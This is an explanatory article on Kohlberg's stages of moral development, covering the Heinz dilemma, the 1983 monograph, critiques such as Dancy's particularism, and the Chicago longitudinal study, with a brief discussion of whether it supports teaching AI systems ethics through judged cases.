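# Kohlberg's stages of moral development and the claim that people learn ethics from particular judgements first

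## Kohlberg's stages and three claims about learning from cases

Kohlberg's stages of moral development are a psychological theory of how people's reasoning about right and wrong changes between childhood and adulthood. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist born in 1927, set out the first version in his 1958 doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago and kept revising it there and later at Harvard. He held that moral reasoning develops through six stages in a fixed order, starting with concrete concerns such as punishment and, in a few people, reaching universal principles of justice.

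Kohlberg interviewed people about moral dilemmas, short stories in which two moral considerations conflict and the listener has to make a choice and justify it. In the best known, the wife of a man named Heinz is dying of cancer, and a druggist in their town has discovered a drug, a form of radium, that might save her. The druggist paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz tries to borrow the money from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to sell the drug for less or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses because he discovered it and intends to make money from it. Heinz gets desperate, breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether he should have done that.

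An answer to this question is a particular judgement, meaning a verdict on one described situation. Kohlberg wanted to know a person's reasons for the verdict and cared little whether it was yes or no. Crain's textbook chapter *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985) explains that the interviewer therefore went on to ask whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him.

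### One story, twelve answers

Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave for their answers to moral dilemmas into six stages, two at each of three levels. At the preconventional level people reason from punishment and self-interest, at the conventional level from social expectations and law, and at the postconventional level from principles they use to judge laws. People at any stage can argue for either answer to a dilemma.

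| Level and stage | What counts as a reason | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional, Stage 1 | Obedience and punishment | He asked first and took nothing big, so nobody will punish him. | Stealing is bad. You get punished for it. |
| Preconventional, Stage 2 | Self-interest and the exchange of favours | They may have children, and he needs someone at home to look after them. | He could get more years in prison than he could stand. |
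| Conventional, Stage 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of family and community | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die. | A decent man doesn't break into shops, and after all he tried nobody would blame him. |
| Conventional, Stage 4 | Law, duty and the social order | The law requires people to help someone in danger. | If everyone broke the law whenever he had a good reason, society couldn't function. |
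| Postconventional, Stage 5 | Rights and agreements that any good society would uphold | Her right to live comes before anyone's property. | Laws are agreements, and people should change a bad one by democratic means. |
| Postconventional, Stage 6 | Universal principles of justice and equal respect | Anyone who did not know which of the three people he would turn out to be would put life before property. | Other patients may need the same dose, and their lives count as much as hers. |

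Most of these answers follow ones in Crain's chapter. The Stage 4 answer in favour of the theft comes from McGill University, which describes two adults who reach opposite verdicts on Heinz but both appeal to what the law demands. The Stage 3 and Stage 6 answers against the theft are illustrations that fit the definitions.

Kohlberg defined the stages by the form of an answer, which is the structure of a person's reasons, rather than its content, which is the choice he makes and the values he names. One boy gave both of the Stage 2 answers in turn and was at Stage 2 throughout. People at different stages can also give the same answer. A Stage 1 child and a Stage 4 adult may both say that stealing is against the law, but the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what laws do for a society. The words a person uses do not establish his stage either. People at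 Stage 4 often talk about a "right to life", but when pressed they base that right on the authority of their group or their religion.

In practice the separation is less clean than the table makes it look. The vast majority of Stage 1 children oppose the theft, according to Crain, and the typical Stage 3 answer supports it. At Stage 6 form and content nearly merge. Kohlberg thought that if Heinz, his wife and the druggist each reasoned without knowing which of the three he or she would be, all would agree that the wife must be saved. The Stage 6 answer against the theft gets around this only by adding a fact, the other patients, that is not in the story. (Kohlberg later stopped scoring anyone at Stage 6, partly because he could not find people who reasoned there consistently.)

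### What makes something a stage

The idea of a moral stage came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He had found that children under about 10 or 11 treat rules as fixed by adults or by God, and judge an act mainly by the damage it does. They thought, for example, that a boy who broke 15 cups while helping his mother had done worse than a boy who broke one cup while stealing cookies. Older children judged the boys by what they were trying to do, and thought people could change a rule if everyone agreed. Kohlberg suspected that moral thinking keeps developing through adolescence, as other thinking does. He interviewed boys of 10, 13 and 16, and described stages well beyond Piaget's.

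He also adopted Piaget's view of why thinking changes. On this view, people build the stages themselves, rather than inheriting them genetically or learning them ready-made from parents and teachers. They usually do so because somebody's objection has exposed a weakness in their current thinking. Crain imagines a man who says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it (Stage 4). A woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. The man has no good answer, and the discomfort may push him some way towards Stage 5.

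Kohlberg used "stage" in Piaget's sense, which is much stricter than the ordinary sense of any phase that children tend to go through. One of Piaget's conditions is that the stages come in a fixed order and none can be skipped. In *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, Kohlberg (1968) wrote that people move at different speeds and may stop at any stage for good, but that anyone who moves on must go to the next stage up. A single boy who went from Stage 2 to Stage 4 without passing through Stage 3 would count against the theory, which is why Kohlberg's twenty-year study of Chicago boys matters so much to it.

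Each stage must also be an organised whole, so that a person reasons in the same way about different topics. Kohlberg's scoring manual includes the question "Why should a promise be kept?", and Crain notes that the answers follow the same pattern as answers to the Heinz dilemma. Stage 1 children talk about obeying rules, and Stage 2 children point out that you may need a favour some day from the person you promised. But Kohlberg estimated in 1968 that only about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage.

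Finally, each stage must include the reasoning of the one before it. Someone at Stage 4 still sees that Heinz meant well, which is the Stage 3 point, but now thinks this matters less than what would happen if everybody with a good motive stole. Kohlberg added that the sequence is the same in every culture, because a culture teaches particular beliefs, whereas the stages are ways of reasoning about them.

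### Three claims in one idea

Because the sequence ends in universal principles, it is easily read as a more general claim that people learn ethics by settling particular conflicts first (what Heinz should do, what to do about a broken promise) and reaching universal principles later. Writers who use this idea credit it to *Moral stages* (1983), a monograph in which Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer restated the theory and replied to critics.

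The question of whether people learn ethics from cases first comes up in discussions of AI because some researchers want to use judged cases to guide AI systems. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting questions that people put to an AI system, having the public judge which replies are appropriate, and using those judgements as precedents alongside written principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the main attraction of using cases is that people can often agree about a case while disagreeing about the principle. Someone appealing to Kohlberg would add that moral learners reach principles through cases anyway.

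The claim that people learn ethics from particular judgements first can mean at least three things, and whether Kohlberg's stages support it depends on which one is meant. In all three, a principle is a general moral standard, such as "keep your promises", that is meant to settle many situations, including new ones.

- The order claim: people judge particular cases before they can state general principles.
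- The generalisation claim: people get their principles by generalising over their earlier judgements of cases.
- The training claim: a learner, human or machine, taught through cases will judge new cases by the right principle.

A four-year-old girl might say that her brother was wrong to keep the swing after promising her a turn, and that her father was wrong to call off a promised trip to the pool. If someone asks her why people should keep promises in general, she has no answer. At seven she says firmly that you must always keep a promise, so the order claim is true of her.

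But suppose her grandmother told her the principle, and she has repeated it ever since. Suppose too that her early verdicts came only from disappointment, and that she was just as indignant when the pool closed for repairs, though nobody had promised anything. Then she never had judgements about promises to generalise from, and she would have adopted the principle without those early verdicts. The generalisation claim is false of her, even though the verdicts came years before the principle.

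Now her parents decide to teach her through cases. They tell her twenty short stories about promises and correct her until she gets every verdict right. In each story where somebody breaks a promise, somebody else happens to cry. Then they tell her a new one, about a boy who promised to water a neighbour's tree but let it die after she had moved abroad, where she will never find out. The girl says he did nothing wrong, because nobody was sad. Her twenty correct verdicts fitted "it is wrong to break a promise" and "it is wrong to make people cry" equally well, and she had learned the second. So the training claim is false of her too, even though she judged every training story correctly and can still recite what her grandmother said.

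The example of the invented child shows that evidence for the order claim is not enough to establish the other two, though it cannot show how often one claim holds without the others in real children. The generalisation claim implies something like the order claim, since nobody can generalise from judgements they have not yet made, but the reverse does not hold. The training claim is even more independent. Teaching from cases may work well even if children ordinarily learn some other way, and it may fail even if they ordinarily learn from cases, because the cases a teacher picks can suggest the wrong principle.

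Each claim needs different evidence. To test the order claim, researchers can ask children of various ages for verdicts and for principles and see which come first. To test the generalisation claim, they need something closer to an experiment, in which they change the earlier verdicts and see whether the principle that follows changes too. To test the training claim, they need new cases on which the right principle and its rivals give different answers.

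Kohlberg's own remarks about where values come from do not obviously support the generalisation claim. In his 1971 talk *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, he said that our values "tend to originate inside ourselves as we process our social experience". That rules out simple copying from adults, but "process" could mean many things. The man in Crain's example already has a general view about obeying the law, and he revises it when one counterexample makes him doubt it, rather than forming a principle from many similar verdicts.

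### Concrete reasons and particular cases

Kohlberg's six stages describe a change in the kind of reason people give, from concrete reasons (jail, favours) to abstract ones (rights, equal respect). That change is separate from whether a person is thinking about one case or about a rule for many cases, which is another problem with reading the stages as a move from cases to principles. A small child may hold the general rule "don't steal" for the concrete reason that thieves get punished, and an adult may judge a single case, Heinz's, for an abstract reason about the worth of any human life.

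Crain describes the Stage 1 child as assuming that powerful people have laid down a fixed set of rules. When asked about Heinz, the child says that it's bad to steal, as if nothing else mattered. He reasons from a rule to a case, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the order claim.

Kohlberg's vocabulary makes this harder to see. He used "principle" only for abstract standards such as the Golden Rule, which he contrasted with concrete moral rules like the Ten Commandments. But a concrete rule such as "thou shalt not steal" is still general, because it covers every theft. So when Kohlberg says that principles come late, he means that a certain kind of justification comes late, and a child could have been applying general rules for years before then.

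Kohlberg's interviews with a boy called Richard show that a person's reason for valuing life can change while the value continues to apply to everyone. At 16, asked whether a doctor should kill a fatally ill woman who wants to die because of her pain, Richard said that God put life into everybody and that killing a person almost destroys a part of God. Kohlberg placed this answer at Stage 4 because Richard valued all human life but based that value on respect for God's authority. By 24, Richard was saying that human life has inherent value, whether or not any particular individual values it, and Kohlberg placed him at Stage 6.

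Much younger children can hold general rules too. In the 1971 talk, Kohlberg described how his son, at four, refused to eat meat because it is bad to kill animals. Although his parents argued that some killing is justified, he stayed a vegetarian for six months. This is one father's anecdote, and it doesn't refute the order claim, because the boy may well have reacted to particular animals before he stated a rule.

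Another anecdote in the same talk fits the generalisation claim better. Kohlberg's second-grade son said he did not want to be one of the bad boys, and explained that these were the ones who don't put their books back and get yelled at. He seems to have drawn a general standard from watching a number of scoldings. Kohlberg thought the boy's teacher would have been surprised to hear that this was the moral lesson she had been teaching.

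## What Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer wrote in 1983

*Moral stages*, the book that writers cite for the idea that people settle particular conflicts first, is much more abstract than Kohlberg's stories about his sons. Kohlberg and his colleagues published it after 25 years of revision and criticism, and followed it in 1985 with a short summary in the journal *Human Development*. This section relies on the book's table of contents, other writings by Kohlberg and his collaborators, and secondary accounts, not on the full text of the book or its summary, so it is a better guide to their position than to their wording.

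### A narrower theory

Kohlberg and colleagues now described the theory as a "rational reconstruction of the ontogenesis of justice reasoning". Ontogenesis is development within one person's lifetime. Justice reasoning is the part of moral thinking that deals with competing claims, such as the druggist's claim to his property and the wife's claim to her life. A rational reconstruction orders the ways of handling such claims and explains why each can solve problems that the previous one could not.

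This is a smaller claim than the one people usually take from Kohlberg, who had earlier presented his stages as covering all of moral reasoning. The change was partly a redescription of the existing stages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* points out that his familiar stage descriptions each centre on a different theme, such as prudence, benevolence or social welfare. Kohlberg had advanced the theory for about fifteen years before he seriously looked for "justice operations" in every stage.

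The narrowing leaves most of ethics outside the theory, which is already a problem for anyone who cites the book on how people "learn ethics". The word "reconstruction" is a bigger problem, because an argument that Stage 4 handles conflicts better than Stage 3 doesn't show how a person gets from one to the other. Similarly, someone can explain why fractions solve problems that whole numbers can't without knowing how any particular child came to understand fractions.

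Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer also distinguish hard stages from soft ones. Hard stages meet all of Piaget's strict conditions. Soft stages form a recognisable progression but don't meet all of them, usually because the progression depends on how people reflect on themselves and on the meaning of their lives. James Fowler's stages of religious faith are an example of soft stages. Kohlberg thought his own stages of justice reasoning were hard stages.

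He also speculated about a seventh stage, which he classed as soft. It concerns the question "Why be moral?", which someone might still ask after working out what justice requires. In *Beyond Justice Reasoning*, Kohlberg and Ryncarz (1990) took this to be a question about whether a rational being's existence has meaning, not about what a person gains by being moral. They drew on Spinoza's idea of union with something more eternal than oneself. They left it to justice reasoning to settle conflicts, so a person who reached Stage 7 would have no new way of deciding what Heinz should do, and Stage 7 is not a more general principle at the top of the sequence.

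### Two types of judgement at one stage

People at the same stage differed in ways that the stage score didn't measure, so Kohlberg divided each stage into substages A and B. At substage A, a person treats rules as fixed, believes their validity comes from an outside authority and sees the dilemma from only one side. At substage B, a person sees rules as adaptable, can take the other person's perspective and thinks their own judgement holds for everyone in the same situation.

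Snarey and Samuelson (2014) explain in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* that researchers later gave up the word "substage" because people did not always move from A to B, and neither substage formed an organised whole. They renamed A and B "types", after the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", which are deliberately extreme descriptions. Scorers assign a type mainly by the content of an answer, but they assign a stage by its form.

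The types bear on whether general standards come late. Snarey and Samuelson report a six-year study in several cultures that found both types at every stage in the sample, from Stage 2 to the borderline between Stages 4 and 5. Type B became more common with age, though a few people went back to A. If B can occur at Stage 2, somebody who reasons from self-interest and the exchange of favours may think, without having reached Stage 5, that his verdict on Heinz applies to any husband in Heinz's position.

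Kohlberg also thought the types helped explain why some people act on their judgements. He had interviews with 26 students who had taken part in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, where an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. None of the type A students stopped, while 18% of those the scorers found ambiguous did, as did 86% of the type B students, whatever their stage. With 26 students in three groups, one more or less would change these percentages noticeably, but the gap is very wide.

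### The retreat on Stage 6

One heading in the monograph is "The attenuation of stage 6". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research around the world and statistical reanalysis of existing interviews had left too little reliable data to support the stage. Stage 5 was then the highest stage supported by evidence. People at this stage appeal to at least two competing sets of principles, one about promoting welfare and the other about respecting individual liberty.

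In the 1983 book, Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer stopped claiming to have found Stage 6, which is mostly what "reaching universal principles later" describes. The book is therefore a weak source for a sequence that ends in universal principles. The summary still has some basis without Stage 6, since people at Stage 5 believe in some rights that any society should uphold.

Losing Stage 6 was also awkward for the theory. In *The Character of Moral Development*, the philosopher Dwight Boyd, who worked with Kohlberg on Stage 6, explains that this endpoint defined what counted as moral thinking and supplied the standard by which Kohlberg ranked one way of thinking above another. In Boyd's account, a theory of development needs some idea of what people are developing towards, even if hardly anyone reaches it.

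### What Kohlberg assumed before he interviewed anyone

Kohlberg and colleagues distinguished the assumptions they brought to their research from the conclusions they drew from it. The nine assumptions were metaethical, meaning they were about what moral judgements are, not which ones are correct. Kohlberg thought he couldn't do without them. In a passage that Boyd quotes, he wrote that if a psychologist doesn't start with some philosophical definition of the moral, morality "becomes synonymous with all valuing".

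| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Value relevance | Nobody can call a change in moral thinking "development" without a view of what counts as better. |
| Phenomenalism | To judge an act morally, we have to know what the person doing it took himself to be doing. |
| Universality | Some moral standards hold for people in every culture. |
| Prescriptivism | A moral judgement tells people what they ought to do and is more than a description. |
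| Cognitivism | Moral judgements rest on reasons and are more than expressions of feeling. |
| Formalism | People can agree on what makes a judgement a moral one while disagreeing about what is right. |
| Principledness | People make moral judgements by applying general rules or principles. |
| Constructivism | People build their moral standards in dealing with one another, and neither inherit them nor simply absorb them. |
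| Primacy of justice | The central task of morality is to settle competing claims fairly. |

(Three of these names, universality, prescriptivity and constructivism, are also among the nine criteria that scorers use to tell type A from type B, but the two lists are separate.)

Formalism lets Kohlberg score an answer without regard to whether Heinz should steal. On this view, an act belongs to morality only if a moral reason guides or justifies it. Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, trace this back to Immanuel Kant, for whom moral action means dutifully following formal rules and has nothing to do with personal goals. They object that psychologists built this one philosophy into the study of everybody's moral development. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Kohlberg never tried measuring progress by any rival standard, but suggests that his stages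 would probably look just as orderly to a rule-utilitarian, who judges rules by the welfare they produce, as long as the rule-utilitarian's idea of welfare gives enough weight to justice and rights. Neither side had tested this conjecture.

Universality is the claim that some moral standards are valid in all cultures. It is easy to confuse with universalisability and reversibility. A judgement is universalisable if the person making it would apply it to anyone in a relevantly similar situation, so if Heinz should steal, any other husband in his situation should too. A judgement is reversible if the person would accept it from every position in the dilemma, including the druggist's. We can't infer from any of the three how a person acquired a standard. For example, a child who says that nobody may ever hit anybody is making a judgement about everyone in every situation, but her mother may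 have taught it to her.

When Kohlberg discussed the source of universal principles, he didn't mention earlier judgements about particular cases. In an essay on religion he wrote with Power, he recalls telling a bishop that public schools should teach the morality of natural law. According to that tradition, people know universal principles of justice by reason, without needing any particular revelation.

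### Are general standards there from the start?

Principledness seems to conflict directly with the idea that people begin with particular judgements, because it makes applying a general standard part of what a moral judgement is. Kohlberg similarly wrote, in a passage quoted by Boyd, that ever since his thesis he had defined developing morality by a "moral point of view" that implied "judging and acting on principles".

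It would be odd, though, to read this as saying that a Stage 1 child has universal principles, because she has only a rule against stealing. In Boyd's account, people use principles to compare acts when rules conflict, and a Stage 1 child has nothing of that kind.

So the answer is yes, if "general standards" includes rules, and what children acquire later is a way of choosing between them. But Kohlberg brought the assumption of principledness to the interviews, so it can't serve as evidence about what children do. A researcher who assumes that every moral judgement applies a rule will tend to find a rule behind every verdict, even those that came only from a feeling about the case.

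### Building a stage and generalising from cases

According to the generalisation claim, people learn morality by induction, from many judgements to what they have in common. Constructivism describes different steps by which people get new standards.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes those steps. A person begins by trial and error, distinguishes the elements of situations he meets and unifies them under some overarching idea. He then applies that idea to whatever comes up and explains away what doesn't fit. When the exceptions become too many or too serious, the structure loosens and he gets by on improvised additions. Eventually he builds a new structure that covers both the old cases and the exceptions, and the process starts again. He is largely unaware of all this.

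Suppose a teenager judges people by whether they mean well, which is Stage 3 reasoning. She approves of Heinz, and of a neighbour who drove too fast to get his son to hospital. Then she hears of two husbands, both devoted and desperate, who want the druggist's last dose. Their motives are equally good, so she can't choose between them by motive. She might say that whoever asked first should have it, but then find she doesn't believe this if the other man's wife is sicker. Eventually she starts to think about what procedure a town could announce in advance and apply to everyone, which is closer to Stage 4.

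If she had been generalising from her verdicts, each well-meaning person she approved of would have strengthened the principle "judge people by their motives", and fifty such cases would have left her more firmly at Stage 3. She moved on because of one conflict that her principle couldn't resolve, and her new idea wasn't a common feature of her old verdicts. This example is invented, and it shows only that the two accounts predict different things.

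Kohlberg also gave other people a large part in moral development. In Boyd's account, people make sense of their relations with others partly through role-taking, which means seeing a situation from someone else's position, and the stages are the patterns of understanding that result. According to Nucci, an educational psychologist, people in Kohlberg's theory develop by gradually separating morality from personal preference, practical advantage, obedience and convention. This is a further reason to doubt that Kohlberg had induction in mind, since induction means generalising from what cases share.

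### How far the attribution holds

The passage closest to the idea of moving from particular resolutions to principles is Boyd's description of principles as "flexible attempts to integrate solutions to difficult problems into coherent patterns". People must reach solutions before they can integrate them. The encyclopedia's account of stage change is similar in one respect: people unify many observations under one idea, a process its author compares to building a theory.

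Other passages suggest the opposite. Kohlberg and Ryncarz wrote that justice reasoning exists to resolve competing claims "on the basis of a norm or principle", which puts the principle before the resolution. When Kohlberg defined Stage 6 in 1968, he wrote of principles that people choose because they are comprehensive, universal and consistent. He did not include fitting most of one's past verdicts among these reasons, although a principle that contradicted all those verdicts would presumably have little appeal.

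The claim that people learn ethics from particular judgements first therefore has partial support. It holds for principles in Kohlberg's narrow sense, since people judge many cases before they have any such principles, but it does not hold for every kind of general standard.

The generalisation claim has much less support. Boyd's remark is compatible with it, but he was explaining what principles do for someone who already has them, and "integrate" could include rejecting some of the solutions. Kohlberg's theory of how stages change is more a rival to the generalisation claim than a version of it. A passage in the 1983 text explicitly stating that people generalise from the conflicts they have resolved would justify the citation, but it would fit badly with the constructivism that Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer assumed.

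The stage theory does not support the training claim, because it describes how reasoning develops, not whether a set of cases will teach the right standard. Stages are defined by the form of reasoning, so a student could move up a stage and still reach the wrong verdict. Kohlberg came to doubt that a teacher could leave everything to the students' own reasoning. Snarey and Samuelson quote him as saying in 1978 that a moral educator must also teach "value content and behavior", so long as students share in making the rules.

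People who want to use judged cases to guide AI systems don't necessarily need Kohlberg. Feng and colleagues base their proposal on casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning that examines the circumstances of each case, and on the common law, in which judges develop principles by deciding cases. Both traditions concern how a community can justify and refine its standards, so they don't depend on how children learn ethics.

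### Can people judge well without principles?

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued since the early 1980s that moral principles aren't worth reaching, or at least that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on them. Philosophers call this view moral particularism. It challenges an assumption behind everything so far, that principles are worth reaching.

Dancy thinks that the force of any moral consideration can change depending on what else is true of the case. If you borrow a book from a man, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you discover that he stole it from a library, then in Dancy's view your having borrowed it from him is no reason at all to return it to him. Anyone who follows a principle such as "return what you borrow" assumes that one consideration counts in the same direction everywhere, so the principle will sooner or later mislead them. A good judge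 looks at how the features of the particular case bear on one another.

If Dancy is right, principledness is a false account of good moral judgement, and Kohlberg was wrong to rank people who reason from principles highest. It would also follow that someone who generalised from her sound judgements of cases might judge worse afterwards.

One possible reply is to add the exception to the principle: return what you borrow unless the lender stole it. But that exception may need its own exception, for instance if the library had earlier taken the book from the lender's family. A particularist will doubt that the list of exceptions ever ends.

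Boyd's account of principles allows another reply. He borrows John Dewey's description of a principle as "a method and scheme for judging", and denies that principles dictate a single answer to every problem. On his view, being principled means considering the relevant perspectives every time, even if the answers differ. Dancy's example doesn't count against a principle like that, because someone who considers how things look to the lender, the borrower and the library will notice the theft. But such a principle gives less guidance. People who follow it know whose position to think about but not how much weight to give each, and a particularist says they need judgement to decide that.

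Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), based on how people learn moral words. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts unfair. She then applies the word to new acts, and other people mostly agree with her. This would be very hard to explain if unfair acts had nothing in common beyond being called unfair. If they do share a pattern, a principle describes it, however complicated.

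Dancy can accept that the child has picked up on something general and still deny that she is using a principle. The pattern might consist of overlapping resemblances that nobody could write down in a usable form. The reply therefore succeeds against the idea that moral judgement involves nothing general, but not against the more modest idea that a person can judge well without having a principle to consult. So the training claim must be compatible with the possibility that a learner might judge new cases correctly but be unable to state the principle that her verdicts fit.

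### The return of Stage 6

Kohlberg later revised the monograph's account of Stage 6. With Boyd and Levine he wrote "The Return of Stage 6", which appeared in German in 1986 and in English in 1990, three years after Kohlberg's death. They no longer described the stage only in terms of justice, but based it on respect for persons, which they thought requires two attitudes that can conflict.

In the long passage that Boyd quotes, benevolence means trying to promote another person's good and prevent harm to them, and it depends on empathy. Justice means settling incompatible claims by treating the people who make them, for a moment, as separate individuals with equal rights. Each attitude limits the other. Someone who wants to help Heinz's wife may not simply disregard the druggist's rights, and someone working out those rights may not lose sight of what would be good for everyone involved.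 Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer found both attitudes in the golden rule, with "do unto others" expressing benevolence and "do not do unto others" expressing justice.

A woman called Joan gives some idea of what such reasoning might look like in practice. Snarey and Samuelson describe how Kohlberg and his colleague Ann Higgins presented her, at 32, as an example of postconventional reasoning. She had been dismissed from a job with young people in the care of a court because she let one of them escape to a better place in another state and gave her the bus fare. Joan reached her view of the Heinz dilemma by treating it as a dialogue between competing claims and taking each person's role in turn. Nothing in the description suggests that she was drawing on earlier judgements, though a single interview could hardly rule it out.

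The revised Stage 6 addresses the complaint that Kohlberg's ideal person is a cold calculator, but it doesn't supply the interviews he lacked when he withdrew the stage. The revision also makes the stage harder to find in an interview. Boyd argues that nobody thinking alone can be fully objective about a moral question, because each person's point of view limits his understanding of what is just or kind, and only dialogue can correct that understanding. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* goes further and redefines Stage 6 as a property of discussion between people, which would mean that no individual could be at Stage 6.

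## The twenty-year study of Chicago boys

The best evidence that people go through Kohlberg's stages in order comes from boys who grew up in two Chicago suburbs. Kohlberg first interviewed them in 1955 and 1956, and he and his colleagues interviewed them again every three or four years until 1977. Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the results in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). Because they had followed the same people, they could see whether anyone skipped a stage or moved back down, which they couldn't have learned by comparing 10-year-olds with a different group of 30-year-olds.

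### Who took part

Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985) puts the core sample at 72 boys, while Snarey and Samuelson put it at 84. The archive record of Kohlberg's *Longitudinal Study of Moral Development, 1955-1977* explains both numbers. Kohlberg started with 72 boys and a comparison group of 12 delinquent boys, which makes 84, and later added 12 more participants. He and his colleagues interviewed only 60 of these 96 people more than once. The monograph is about 58 boys, and this is the number to use for claims about change, because measuring change takes more than one interview.

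The original 72 boys were 10, 13 or 16 years old, with 24 at each age. Half came from middle-class families and half from working-class ones, and Kohlberg also balanced the sample between boys who were popular with their classmates and boys who weren't. He gave them the same nine dilemmas. By the last round of interviews, the youngest were in their early thirties and the oldest were about 37.

The study included no girls, and more than a third of the participants never gave a second interview. If the men who stayed in touch were more settled or better educated than those who dropped out, the results would make development look smoother than it is.

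### How an answer becomes a stage score

Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues wrote a scoring manual for assigning a stage based on what somebody says. It contains more than 500 model reasons, called criterion judgements, each with examples of matching answers, according to *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001).

Suppose a boy says, "He should steal it. What sort of husband would sit at home and let his wife die?" A scorer would handle this invented answer roughly as follows.

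1. The boy chooses stealing, so his answer goes under the issue of life. (The other issue in the Heinz story is law.)
2. He appeals to the bond between husband and wife. The manual calls a value of this kind a norm.
3. He thinks the bond matters because of what it says about Heinz as a husband. The manual calls this the element, which is the point of upholding the norm.
4. The scorer looks through the criterion judgements for that choice, issue, norm and element, and finds one that says a good husband would do this. It belongs to Stage 3, so the answer scores Stage 3.

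If the boy had said that Heinz should steal the drug because he needs his wife to look after the house, the choice and the issue would have been the same, but the answer would have scored Stage 2.

The scorer repeats this for every reason in the interview that can be matched, then combines the results into a moral maturity score. The score is the average stage, weighted by how much of the person's reasoning falls at each stage and multiplied by 100. Someone with 60% of his reasoning at Stage 3 and 40% at Stage 4 gets 100 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4) = 340. The scale runs from 100 to 500 because the manual has no Stage 6.

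The manual also has a rule that favours higher scores. If a person gives a lower-stage and a higher-stage version of the same reason, the scorer counts only the higher one. This makes sense if each stage includes the one before it, as Kohlberg thought. But it also makes people's answers look more consistent than they were.

### What Colby and colleagues found

The table gives the results that textbooks and reviews usually quote from the monograph.

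| What Colby and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Skipped stages | None |
| Downward moves | About 5% of the changes from one interview to the next |
| Consistency across dilemmas | About two thirds of a person's reasoning at one stage, and nearly all the rest at a neighbouring stage |
| Link with age | A correlation of 0.78 between age and moral maturity score |
| Adults at Stage 4 | About 60% at age 36 |
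| Adults at Stage 5 | Never more than about 10% at any age |

The researchers recorded no skipped stages, which is impressive because the interviews were three or four years apart. A boy could have entered and left Stage 3 between interviews, and they would have recorded a jump from Stage 2 to Stage 4. The long gaps make the low number of downward moves less impressive, because a boy could also have slipped back and recovered between interviews. Colby and her colleagues attributed the downward moves they did find to scoring error. When they interviewed people twice within a few weeks, too short a time for much real change, scores fell at least as often.

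The correlation with age is weaker evidence for stages than it looks. Vocabulary and years of schooling also rise between the ages of 10 and 30, and reasoning that improved smoothly, without stages, could correlate with age just as strongly.

Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph that uses Colby's data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 increasing steadily into young adulthood. Its caption describes the participants as from a relatively high socioeconomic background, although half of Kohlberg's original sample was working class. If people only added new kinds of reasons to their old ones, Stage 3 wouldn't have fallen, though the scoring rule that counts only the higher version of a reason may explain some of the fall.

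The figure for 36-year-olds comes from few people, because only the boys who were 16 at the start could have reached that age during the study. The broad finding that Stage 4 was common among these men and Stage 5 rare is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### The students who went backwards

Earlier results from the same boys had counted against Kohlberg's theory. In 1969 he and Richard Kramer reported that about a fifth of the middle-class participants scored lower in college than they had at the end of high school. A student who talked about rights and duties at 17 might say at 20 that everybody has his own values and nobody can tell Heinz what to do, which sounds like Stage 2. By their mid-twenties, these students' scores had risen again.

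Kohlberg eventually decided that the scoring was at fault. Unlike a Stage 2 child, the student has wondered what makes a moral standard valid and rejected the answer he grew up with. Kohlberg came to see this as a transition out of conventional thinking, and sometimes called it Stage 4½. He and his colleagues also revised the manual to give less weight to which values a person named. Many high-school answers that had scored Stage 5 now scored Stage 4 or lower, so most of the regressions disappeared.

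Critics said that Kohlberg had changed the measure until it agreed with the theory. It can be reasonable to suspect a measure that gives implausible results. But if researchers choose a replacement because its results fit their theory, they can't then use those results to prove the theory.

A related objection is that Kohlberg's team developed the manual on some of the interviews it later scored. Colby and her colleagues had a partial answer to both objections. They wrote the criterion judgements using the interviews of seven participants, and scored the others' interviews without knowing how old the speaker was or what he had said in other years. So the scorers couldn't have given an interview a higher score because it came later, and most of the interviews played no part in writing the criteria.

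This does not make the test fully independent, because the stage definitions behind the criteria came from more than twenty years of work on the same sample. A better test would apply the finished manual to new people, as researchers in Turkey and Israel did. John Murphy and Carol Gilligan's data on American undergraduates reopened the question of whether people regress.

### Moral reasoning in a bar

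The interviews measure how people reason about a fictional druggist when a researcher asks follow-up questions. Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton wanted to know whether people reason the same way about their own decisions. In one study they interviewed people who were drinking in bars or at parties, then again at a university when they were sober. People gave lower-stage reasons about drunk driving than about Kohlberg's dilemmas, and the more they had drunk, the lower they scored.

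After a series of such studies, Krebs concluded in *An Evolutionary Reconceptualization of Kohlberg's Model of Moral Development* (2005) that the model did a poor job of explaining everyday moral judgements and behaviour. In the same year, he and Denton proposed replacing it with a more pragmatic approach that would look at what people use moral judgements for, such as maintaining cooperation. On this view, adults can reason at several stages and use whichever suits the occasion.

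Gibbs (2006), who co-wrote the Chicago monograph, agreed that Krebs and Denton had raised some legitimate questions. He also said that many researchers who build on Kohlberg's work already think his model is inadequate. But he thought it premature to replace the whole approach before considering the improvements others had made to it.

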